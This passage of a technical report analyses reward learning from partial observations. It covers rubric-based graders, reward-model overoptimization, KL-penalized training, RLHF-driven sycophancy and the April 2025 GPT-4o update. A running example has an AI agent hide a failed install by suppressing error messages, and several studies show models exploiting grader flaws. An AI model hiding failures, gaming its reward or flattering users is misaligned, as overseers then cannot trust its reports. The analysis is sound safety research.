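Coyne recommends splitting the labeling into separate questions and using the account that suits each. In the installation task, people with technical knowledge and access to the machine could establish what happened, and a different group could decide how bad a hidden failure is. That would avoid averaging disputes about facts with disputes about values, but it would still require someone to inspect the machine.

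### Graders that work from a checklist

Many developers now use a language model to check each output against a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. A cheaper model then graded the answers during training. In the simplest version, each criterion j has a weight w_j and a verdict c_j, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and

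reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

Training with a rubric worked best when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on ratings without a rubric. On multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. The science result is stronger evidence because those questions have known answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench answers.

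A rubric can cause the hiding problem even when no one holds a false belief. Suppose a grader gives an installation log 1 point if it confirms the drivers, 10 if it confirms CUDA and 5 if it contains no error messages. Each criterion is sensible. The table compares these points with the true returns at r = 5, with 5 added to every return to put both on the same scale (calculated for this report).

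| Run | Points | True return plus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both installations succeed | 16 | 16 |
| Stop after the drivers | 6 | 6 |
| CUDA fails visibly | 1 | 1 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | 6 | −4 |

The rubric scores every run correctly except the hidden failure, which gets 10 points too many. An evaluator with p_H = 0 would give the same scores, so hiding failures always raises the agent's score. Taking 10 points off any log that doesn't mention CUDA gives the scores of an evaluator with p_H = 1 and brings back the overjustification at p = 0.2. Every fixed score for a silent log between −4 and 6 points corresponds to some level of suspicion, whether or not the rubric's writer intended one.

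### Misjudged and missing criteria

In the example, the grader applied the rubric perfectly, but the rubric was at fault. Graders also make mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the graders' verdicts.

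Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. Both graders made the same types of mistake. About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, and another third to answers where the grader treated something unstated as present. A grader that makes the second mistake could give credit for an installation that a log never mentions.

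The strong grader did not solve the problem of missing criteria. When using the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its answers had become 2.8 times as long.

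Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a reason. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way an answer could go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges without a rubric were also told to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. That instruction may account for part of the reversal, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to explain this way.

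Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the same process over time with an 8-billion-parameter model. On medical questions unlike those in training, the training grader's score rose to 72%. A stronger grader's score also rose at first, but it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If the training grader had only been too strict or too lenient by a fixed amount, the two graders' scores would not have moved in opposite directions.

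Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion can be exploited every time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The score still fell from its peak, by 16.4 points on science questions compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. A hidden and a visible CUDA failure differ only on the criterion about error messages. When a longer rubric includes that criterion, hiding the failure scores higher, and when dropout removes it, the two tie, so hiding still scores higher on average (worked here).

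In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a grader to study how models find them during training. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the grader's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise, a blessing or certain words. A small model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers. The six resulting models all did worse on a benchmark for their task than a model trained without the bonus. Self-praise did the most damage on HealthBench, where the score fell to 36.1%, compared with 47.4% after training without the bonus and 42.8% before training.

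In the other two settings the model never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the rewarded features were too rare in those tasks for the model to come across them. Likewise, an agent that never tries `2>/dev/null` will not learn from this kind of training that using it increases its reward, however highly the rubric scores it.

### The predictions when no person holds a belief

An automated grader can score a log without anyone forming a view about it. The first prediction, that training selects what looks good, still holds if "looks good" means scoring well with the grader that supplies the reward. Training also has to come across the high-scoring behavior, as the two settings without exploitation show.

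The second prediction holds for any score, as its proof requires. In the installation rubric, with the scales aligned as above, hiding at p = 0.5 raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 5 and the score from 8.5 to 11, so hiding meets the definition of deceptive inflation. But the grader may have applied its criteria correctly, and no person is misled unless someone later relies on the score or the log.

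The threshold for hiding is simpler with a written rubric because there is no suspicion to estimate. Hiding is rewarded when a silent log gets more points than a visible failure, and a developer can check that before training by grading one of each. With people, the same check would require knowing what they believe and how they weigh it. The rubric check is reliable only if the grader treats later logs the same way, and the rising share of wrong credits with GPT-4o-mini suggests that grading can change as the agent's outputs change.

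The fourth prediction, that a learner who knows the evaluator can recover human values up to the ambiguity, is of little use here. Two developers might have r = 5 and r = 45 and still write the same three criteria. Their graders would return identical scores, so a learner could not tell which developer minds hidden failures more, however many scores it saw. The learner can recover only the values that come from the rubric or the grading model.

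The fifth prediction, that small errors about the evaluator cause small errors about values, does not extend to pass-or-fail criteria either. Lang and colleagues prove it for an evaluator who averages over possible explanations, so that a slightly different belief gives a slightly different score. But if a grader awards 10 points whenever its estimated probability of a hidden failure is below 50%, a change in that estimate from 49% to 51% lowers the score by 10 points.

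## Reward models trained on limited data, and limited optimization

The theory assumes that training makes perfect use of the labels, whether they come from people or a rubric. With limited comparisons and limited optimization, the learned reward can differ from G_obs, and the trained agent may stop well short of the highest-scoring policy.

### What the reward model reads

A reward model reads some record of a run and outputs a score, but its record may differ from the one the rater saw.

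Suppose that raters check a system log and so discover every hidden failure, while the reward model reads only the installation log. The raters value an honest stop at 1 and a hidden failure at −9, but both produce the same silent log, so the reward model has to give them the same score. If a share s of the silent logs in the training data hid a failure, and the model fits the average of the raters' values, that score is

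(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−9) = 1 − 10s.

This is the formula for G_obs at r = 5, with s replacing the suspicion p_H (calculated for this report). Hiding raises the agent's score when s is below 0.5, even though no rater held a false belief. If the data come from an agent that rarely hid anything, s will be low, and it will stay low when the agent starts to hide more. A reward model fitted to comparisons has the same problem, though its score won't be exactly this average.

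A reward model can also pick up details that the rater missed. Suppose that raters always notice an error near the top of a log but miss 80% of errors deep in it, and that those who miss one treat the log as silent. At p_H = 0.3, they value a failure with an early error at −4 and one with a buried error at 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × (−2) = −2.4 on average. A model that reads the whole log can learn this difference and then reward the agent for burying errors. A model that detects only whether a log contains an error message would give both logs −3.2 if they were equally common in training. It overrates both failures but gives the agent no incentive to bury errors (calculated here).

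Giving the reward model more information than the raters had doesn't correct their labels. A reward model given the full list of commands could detect `2>/dev/null` every time and still learn that raters don't mind it.

### Low average error, large loss

Suppose the reward model receives exactly the same input as the raters but was trained on few examples of some behavior. The suspicious evaluator with p_H = 0.7 correctly rates honest logging above hiding errors, by 3.5 to 2.5. If the agent hid errors in 1% of the training attempts, and the reward model scores honest logging correctly but overrates hiding by 2, its average error over the training data is only 0.02, on a scale where returns run from −9 to 11. But hiding now scores 4.5, so full optimization selects it, at a true loss of 2.5 (calculated for this report).

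In 2024, Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that this can happen at any fixed level of average error. Their results point in two directions, depending on which quantity one fixes first:

- If the data distribution is fixed and gives every action in every situation some probability, then a low enough average error guarantees a small loss.
- If the permitted error is fixed, some data distributions allow a reward model that meets it and still makes a bad policy optimal. This happens when the behavior of the bad policy is rare enough in the data.

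In the example, an average error below 0.01 would rule out the wrong choice, because hiding makes up 1% of the data and its score would have to rise by at least 1 relative to honest logging for the reward model to prefer it. If the agent had hidden errors only once in 10,000 attempts, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. The negative result shows that, in the worst case, a reward model with low error can lead to a large loss. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces such a model.

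Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that shows where the danger comes from. The learned reward misjudges a policy's average value by at most

C × (root-mean-square error on the training data),

where C measures how far the policy's behavior departs from those data. To get C, one divides each output's probability under the policy by its probability in the data, squares the ratio, averages over the data and takes the square root. For an agent that always hides, when 1% of the data hid errors, C is 10. The root-mean-square error in the example is 0.2, so the bound is 2, which is exactly how much the model overrates hiding (calculated here).

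Developers can lower C by choosing which outputs people label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related bound and derives a way to sample outputs for labeling so that they cover the policies training might pass through. It concentrates on coverage because, when rewards are bounded, the error on the labeled outputs is bounded too, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. In the installation task, this would mean asking raters about many more silent logs, which would correct the reward model's mistakes but not the mistakes raters make.

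### Overoptimization since 2022

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the human and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized a language model against a small reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

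d × (a − b ln d),

with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less decline, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

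Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)).

Moving further from the starting model therefore helps only until K reaches about ln M. A test of the dependence on M used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fit well, though growth in proportion to ln M fit nearly as well. If the formula is right, 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by only about 40% (calculated here).

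In these experiments, the gold model and the smaller reward models read the same text. The gold score therefore corresponds to G_obs, the value a rater would assign, and the decline measures only the reward model's mistakes, not those raters make because they have a partial view.

### Training held near the starting model

With r(y) for the learned reward of an output y, π₀ for the starting model's probabilities, π for the trained model's, and τ for the weight of the usual penalty on moving away from the starting model, training maximizes

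(average of r under π) − τ × KL(π, π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's outputs. It is zero if the two models are the same and positive otherwise. The best policy has an exact formula. Define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ ln Z. If we substitute this for r, the objective becomes

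τ ln Z − τ × KL(π, π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. So the penalized optimum keeps every output the starting model could produce and reweights each by e^(r/τ). For two options, the odds of choosing one over the other change by a factor of e^(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference in learned reward.

We can treat the CUDA decision as one choice between normal logging and hiding errors, and score each option by its average. At p = 0.5, p_H = 0.3 and r = 5, hiding has a learned advantage of 1. Suppose the starting model hides errors 1% of the time. With τ = 1, the odds of hiding rise by a factor of 2.7, and the agent hides errors in 2.7% of attempts. With τ = 0.2, the factor is 148 and the rate is 60%. The table, which we calculated for this report, shows the rate at other levels of suspicion.

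| Suspicion p_H | Learned advantage of hiding | Hiding at τ = 1 | Hiding at τ = 0.2 | Hiding at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.9% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.7% | 60% | almost 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 11% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6% | 0.08% | under 0.01% |

With a penalty, training still raises the rate of hiding when p_H is below the original threshold of 0.5 and lowers it when p_H is above, but the rate changes gradually with p_H instead of switching sharply as in the third prediction. The agent hides more than half the time only when p_H is below 0.32 at τ = 0.2, or below 0.45 at τ = 0.05. At τ = 1 it never hides that often, since even with a completely trusting evaluator, training raises the rate only to 11%.

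Two quantities that had no effect on the original threshold now matter, by this report's own calculation. One is the chance of success, p. The learned advantage of hiding is (1 − p)(5 − p_H(5 + r)), so if CUDA installs 90% of the time instead of 50%, the advantage at p_H = 0.3 falls from 1 to 0.2. At τ = 0.2, this lowers the rate of hiding from 60% to 2.7%.

How reliably raters choose also matters. If their β is 0.1 and the learner assumes it is 1, every learned reward gap shrinks to a tenth of its size. At τ = 0.2, the agent then hides errors in only 1.6% of attempts. But noisy labels impair useful learning just as much, and if a developer compensates by rescaling the rewards or lowering τ, the agent goes back to hiding errors.

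At τ = 0.2 and p_H = 0.3, training raises the apparent value from 3.51 to 4.1 and lowers the true value from 3.475 to 2. Any loss of true value relative to the starting model must still appear as inflation or overjustification, because penalized training never lowers the apparent value. The agent can fall short of the best policy without showing either one if training has not moved it far enough from the starting model.

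Fluri and colleagues show that the penalty does not, in general, protect against errors in the reward model if the starting model gives some bad output a low enough probability. In the installation task with p_H = 0.7 and τ = 1, for example, an accurate reward model would score hiding 1 below the alternative. To raise the probability of hiding from 1% to 50%, the reward model has to overrate it by 5.6, which is an average error of 0.056 over the starting model's outputs. If hiding starts at one in a million, the reward model has to overrate it by 14.8, but the average error is only 0.000015 (calculated here). The average error shrinks even though the rarer output needs a larger mistake, because that mistake is weighted by the output's probability.

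Capping the reward model's scores does help. If it could never score a run above 11, the highest true return, hiding that starts at a rate of one in a million would reach at most 0.2%. Without such a cap, a KL penalty can fail badly when extreme scores are too common, a problem known as catastrophic Goodhart. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, rather than KL divergence, keeps the learned reward from inflating without bound for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

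### How fast training gets there

The reweighting formula describes completed training. Actual training may stop earlier, which makes the starting probabilities matter even more. If an agent facing the same choice is trained without a penalty, using small, exact steps of policy gradient (the usual method for language models), the log-odds of hiding grow at a rate of 2q(1 − q) times the learned advantage of hiding, where q is the current rate of hiding. An agent that starts at one in 10,000 needs about 93 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at one in 100 (worked here). Both would end up always hiding if training went on forever.

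*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for a simplified kind of policy. If a reward model is wrong only about outputs that are improbable at the start, its errors barely affect training of a given length. This does not contradict Fluri and colleagues, because they study policies that are already optimal. The permitted initial probability of these outputs shrinks exponentially with training time, so it must be extremely small for long training runs.

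They also show that some reward errors help training. Policy gradient can get stuck on a mediocre output that is common at the start, and scoring that output too low pushes the model toward better ones. Suspicion of silent logs could have this effect on an agent that usually stops after the drivers when it should try CUDA. At p = 0.5 and p_H = 0.7, stopping appears to be worth −6 instead of 1. This increases honest logging's lead over stopping from 2.5 to 9.5, so the agent switches 3.8 times as fast (this report's calculation). At p = 0.2, where stopping is the best policy, the same error only does harm.

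How accurately a reward model ranks outputs is a poor guide to how well it trains an agent. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can train an agent arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the agent usually produces. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4, even when they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors that are harmless under their theory.

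### Drift toward agreeing with the user

The reweighting formula also predicts which habits training will strengthen. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply it to sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief.

Let g(y) be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. After training, the rate of agreement is the starting model's average of g × e^(r/τ), divided by its average of e^(r/τ), which is Z. Subtracting the original rate gives

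change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(r/τ)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's replies. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing replies carry more than their share of the exponential weight. If the penalty is strong, r/τ is small and e^(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, so the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/τ. Since g is either 0 or 1, this equals

q(1 − q) × (mean reward of agreeing replies − mean reward of correcting replies) / τ,

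where q is the starting rate of agreement. So the direction of the first small drift depends only on which group has the higher mean reward.

The same calculation works for any habit, including hiding errors. With q = 0.01 and a gap of 1, the approximation gives a rise to 2.0% at τ = 1, compared with an exact figure of 2.7%. At τ = 0.2 it gives 6%, compared with an exact figure of 60% (calculated here). Shapira and colleagues remark that a model already confident in its answer, with q near 0 or 1, hardly drifts. This is true of the first small drift but unreliable when the penalty is weak, as the 60% figure shows.

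Strong optimization can even raise agreement where weak optimization lowers it, because the exponential favors rare high scores. Suppose that half of all replies agree with the user and that every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing replies, 90% score 0 and 10% score 5, for a mean of 0.5. Under weak optimization (τ = 5), agreement falls from 50% to 49%. Under strong optimization (τ = 1), it rises to 85%, because the agreeing replies that score 5 receive most of the weight (calculated for this report).

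#### When raters' bias produces the gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting replies to the raters. Let B be the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, taken over random pairs of one agreeing and one correcting reply to the same prompt. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices and there are unlimited comparisons, the gap equals B. Weak optimization then increases agreement exactly when B is positive.

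Agreement can fall even when raters prefer it in most pairs, because a few corrections that they strongly prefer can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth, B is −0.11 and agreement falls (calculated for this report).

A positive B no longer guarantees a positive gap when no single score per reply fits the choices, as with uneven attention or mixed groups of raters. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if B exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the model's predicted choice probabilities on these pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, for example, B has to exceed 0.22. B is about that large when raters choose the agreeing reply about 56% of the time in every pair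 (calculated here).

B does not depend on whether raters prefer a reply because they like to see a user supported or because they share the user's mistake. In the installation task, raters have a false belief about silent logs, and the learned advantage of 1 is the same kind of gap as B. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since that person is especially likely to share the belief in the prompt.

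#### Experiments and a proposed correction

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher mean reward.

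They then generated several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model had favored it and less common on the others. This is partly to be expected when a reward model with known preferences picks the replies. But the researchers had measured those preferences on replies that a different model had written under instructions to agree or correct, so the test does show that the preferences carry over to ordinary replies. They did not examine the labels used to train the reward models, so the link to raters remains untested. On most prompts, the reward models favored the correction.

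Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. With m₁ for the starting model's average of e^(r/τ) over agreeing replies and m₀ for the same average over corrections,

λ = τ ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. They prove that this gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result, as measured by KL divergence, among those that agree no more often than the starting model. In the CUDA choice λ comes to 1, exactly the learned advantage, and hiding stays at 1% (worked here).

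Shapira and colleagues derive the correction but do not test it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction requires a detector that recognizes agreement and some way to know that the user is wrong. A program can find `2>/dev/null` in a command, but a developer who could detect every hidden failure would not need to rely on the raters' view of the log. Training also favors replies that the detector misses, since a reply that agrees without triggering it keeps its full reward.

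### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

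OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

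The covariance result explains how such a combination could come to favor agreement over corrections. When developers add reward signals together, the combined gap in mean reward is the weighted sum of the signals' gaps. Suppose, using numbers made up for this report, that the main signal favors corrections by 1 and user ratings favor agreement by 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined reward favors corrections by 0.4. Changing only the weights, to 0.6 and 0.4, makes it favor agreement by 0.2, and training then pushes the model toward agreement. The thumbs-up data also came from the people who had written the prompts, which is the situation where Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias.

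That makes the case a plausible real example of the first prediction, that training selects what looks good to raters. It can't confirm the explanation, because OpenAI published no weights, reward gaps, or training runs that left out one change at a time. OpenAI said only that each change may have played a part, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

The case is weaker evidence about partial views. Users could read every reply in full, and the model hid no failure from them. Some may have formed false beliefs, for example about how good their plans were, but others may simply have enjoyed the praise. Only false beliefs fit the mechanism that Lang and colleagues describe, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between the two. OpenAI's account also contains nothing that corresponds to a level of suspicion, so it can't be used to test the threshold for hiding.

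OpenAI's review before the release had the same problem as the training. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of positive signals from users, including the thumbs-up ratings that the update had trained the model to earn.

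## Whether a better model of the evaluator recovers what people value

Ordinary RLHF treats every label as if the rater had seen the whole run. A developer who knows that raters see only a log could build this into the learning algorithm, which would then search for values that would lead someone with the evaluator's beliefs to make the choices in the data. Lang and colleagues worked out how much of the evaluator's values this method could recover. Their results are the fourth and fifth predictions, and both assume that the developer already knows a great deal about the evaluator.

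### What a known evaluator leaves open

The list G contains the true return of each run. The matrix B contains the evaluator's beliefs, with one row per log and one column per run. Each entry is the probability the evaluator assigns to that run after seeing that log. At p_H = 0.3, the row for the log with only the driver message (the silent log) has 0.7 for the honest stop, 0.3 for the hidden failure and 0 for the other six runs. Multiplying B by G gives one apparent value per log. With unlimited comparisons, the evaluator's choices reveal these apparent values up to a shared constant and nothing else about G.

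Now add another list G′ to the true returns. If BG′ = 0, no apparent value changes, so no choice changes either. Mathematicians call the set of all such lists the kernel of B. Some of them don't correspond to any possible change in values, because the model requires values to add up over states. If Γ is the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for runs, the possible returns are the lists that Γ can produce, called its image. Lang and colleagues prove that two sets of values lead to the same choices exactly when they differ by a constant plus a member of

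ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ.

The learner can recover the returns up to a constant only if the zero list is the sole member of this set.

### Why NumPy is recoverable and CUDA is not

In the NumPy task, a successful install leaves no message. If stopping after Python is worth 1 and a silent success is worth 6, an evaluator who is 90% sure that NumPy installed values a log with only the Python message at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. The learner gets only the 5.5 from this log, which is not enough to determine both values.

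Other logs supply the missing information. Doing nothing leaves an unambiguous empty log, worth 0. A failed NumPy installation is worth −1 without Python and 0 with it, so Python is worth 1. Stopping after Python is therefore worth 0 + 1 = 1, and a silent success is worth (5.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 6. The ambiguity is therefore zero. This calculation assumes that values are additive. If someone valued Python differently depending on what else was installed, comparing the two failures would not give the value of stopping after Python.

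The CUDA task has eight runs and five logs, so the kernel of B has three dimensions. Assuming that values are additive removes only one of them (calculated for this report), so the learner still can't determine the values along the other two.

Feedback does not settle whether people care how a successful installation was logged. The log of a success looks the same with error messages on or off, so, as Lang and colleagues show, feedback fixes only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks both commands equally likely, the true values of 11 and 11 fit the evaluator's choices, but so do 14 with messages off and 8 with messages on. With the second pair of values, at p = 0.5 and r = 5, hiding errors would be worth 2.5 and normal logging 2. A learner with a perfect model of the evaluator could therefore choose to hide errors, losing 2.5 in true value compared with normal logging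 (calculated here).

The other is how bad a hidden failure is. Doing nothing can't serve as a reference point as it did in the NumPy task, because a hidden failure could also have produced the empty log. If the evaluator is equally suspicious of the empty log and the silent log, as Lang and colleagues assume, then at p_H = 0.3 the choices fit a value of 1 for stopping and −9 for a hidden failure, but they also fit −2 for both (calculated for this report).

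Ordinary RLHF learns those last two values because it gives all runs that produce the same log the same value, which is the log's apparent value. An evaluator who really had those values would average equal numbers, get the same apparent value, and make the same choices as the actual evaluator. Knowing the evaluator's beliefs therefore can't by itself rule out the values that ordinary RLHF learns. That takes a further constraint, such as the additive values in the NumPy task.

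Uneven suspicion can help for the same reason. Suppose the evaluator's suspicion is 0.5 for the empty log, which then looks worth −5, and 0.3 for the silent log, which looks worth −2. Comparing visible failures with and without drivers shows that the drivers are worth 1, which explains 1 of the 3 points between the logs. The other 2 must come from the 0.2 difference in suspicion, so a hidden failure is 2/0.2 = 10 worse than stopping, which gives r = 5 (calculated here).

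### Four simulated cases

Lang and colleagues compared an ordinary learner with one that had the evaluator's beliefs built into its training objective, with r = 1.

| Task and evaluator | Ordinary learner | Learner that knows the beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log normally |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, suspicion 0.9 | Log normally | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
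| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% sure of a silent success | Skip NumPy | Log normally | Log normally |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% sure of a silent success | Produce the long log | Log normally | Log normally |

The informed learner found the best policy in both NumPy cases and one of the two CUDA cases. The theory predicts the NumPy successes. It predicts remaining ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck. The feedback was compatible with several answers, and the training procedure happened to settle on a good one. All ten training runs gave the same policy, so the luck didn't come from random variation between runs.

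An informed learner can do worse than an ordinary one. In another of their examples, actions a and b look the same and are equally good, while c is visibly better. With made-up values of 1, 1 and 2, ordinary RLHF correctly picks c. But if the evaluator considers a and b equally likely, values of 5, −3 and 2 also fit the choices, and an informed learner that inferred those values would pick a.

Lang and colleagues suggest looking for learners that act conservatively when the feedback leaves values undetermined. One such learner might consider only policies whose value the feedback determines. In the CUDA task, if it also knows that a success is worth the same with either command, normal logging qualifies but hiding doesn't. At p = 0.5 the agent therefore logs honestly, which avoids deceptive inflation. But stopping doesn't qualify either, so at p = 0.2 the agent attempts an installation that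 will probably fail, and the overjustification remains (both results are worked out here).

### Small errors about beliefs

When there is no ambiguity, the learner can tolerate a slightly wrong description of the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose that it uses B + Δ instead of B, where the error Δ has size at most ρ. Lang and colleagues prove that if ρ is small enough, the inferred returns differ from the true ones by at most

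ρ × ‖G‖ × (a/b²) × (12a²/b² + 1).

Here ‖G‖ is the length of the list of returns, and a and b are the largest and smallest factors by which B stretches a possible list of returns. The formula is rewritten here in terms of a and b. If b is small, some difference in values hardly affects how the logs look. The same limit applies to the error in any policy's estimated value.

In the NumPy task, a small error in the learner's model of the evaluator's beliefs does little harm. If the evaluator is 90% sure of a silent success and the learner assumes 89%, the learner values that success at 6.06 instead of 6 (calculated here).

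The same error can be disastrous in the CUDA task. Suppose the learner knows that a success is worth the same with either command, and the evaluator's suspicion is 0.30 for the silent log and 0.32 for the empty log. Only this difference of 0.02 removes the ambiguity. The table, calculated for this report with r = 5, shows what the learner infers if it has the first suspicion right and the second slightly wrong.

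| Assumed suspicion of the empty log | Inferred value of stopping after the drivers | Inferred value of a hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | −6.7 |
| 0.32 (correct) | 1 | −9 |
| 0.31 | 4 | −16 |
| 0.29 | −8 | 12 |

In the last row, the learner concludes that people like a hidden failure more than a success, which is worth 11. The theorem still holds, because an error of 0.03 is not "small enough" when the learner relies on a difference of 0.02. The theorem fixes the task and the evaluator and then lets the error shrink. For any fixed error, however small, there are evaluators for whom it ruins the inference. Zero ambiguity is therefore a weak guarantee in practice, and a developer would also want to know b.

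### Small errors about choices

The theorem takes the apparent values as given, but a real learner has to compute them from choices, which requires the right choice formula. Lang and colleagues cite Skalse and Abate (2022) for the general warning that a wrong description of how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want.

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the apparent values, but random answers matter even when rare. Suppose an evaluator with β = 1 sees everything and answers at random 1% of the time, while the learner assumes this never happens. The learner then infers a gap of 0.99 between two runs that differ in value by 1, but a gap of only 5.3 between two that differ by 10 (calculated here).

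The slope of the curve explains the difference. To turn a choice probability P into a value gap, the learner inverts the logistic formula, which multiplies a small error in P by 1/(P(1 − P)). That factor is about 5 at a gap of 1 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10. The theorem about beliefs involves no such inversion, because apparent values depend linearly on beliefs.

The distortion is large enough to change what an agent does. In the earlier example with three visible outcomes, 10% random answers raised the minimum chance of success at which the learner favors an attempt from 1/3 to 0.49. With 1% random answers, this threshold is still 0.47 (calculated here). A developer who models the evaluator's beliefs perfectly but overlooks the random answers would still get the threshold wrong.

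### When nobody knows how raters choose

The learner could try to infer the choice formula from the labels too. Xing proves that this is impossible in the attention model, where the log-odds of a choice are η + β × (value gap), with an attention multiplier β and a default η for each pair. Pick any values at all and any attention multipliers that aren't negative. Setting each default to

η = observed log-odds − β × (value gap)

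then reproduces the data exactly.

For example, if raters choose a silent log over a visible failure 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.41. Each row below fits that rate equally well (calculated here).

| Value gap in favor of the silent log | Attention multiplier β | Default η |
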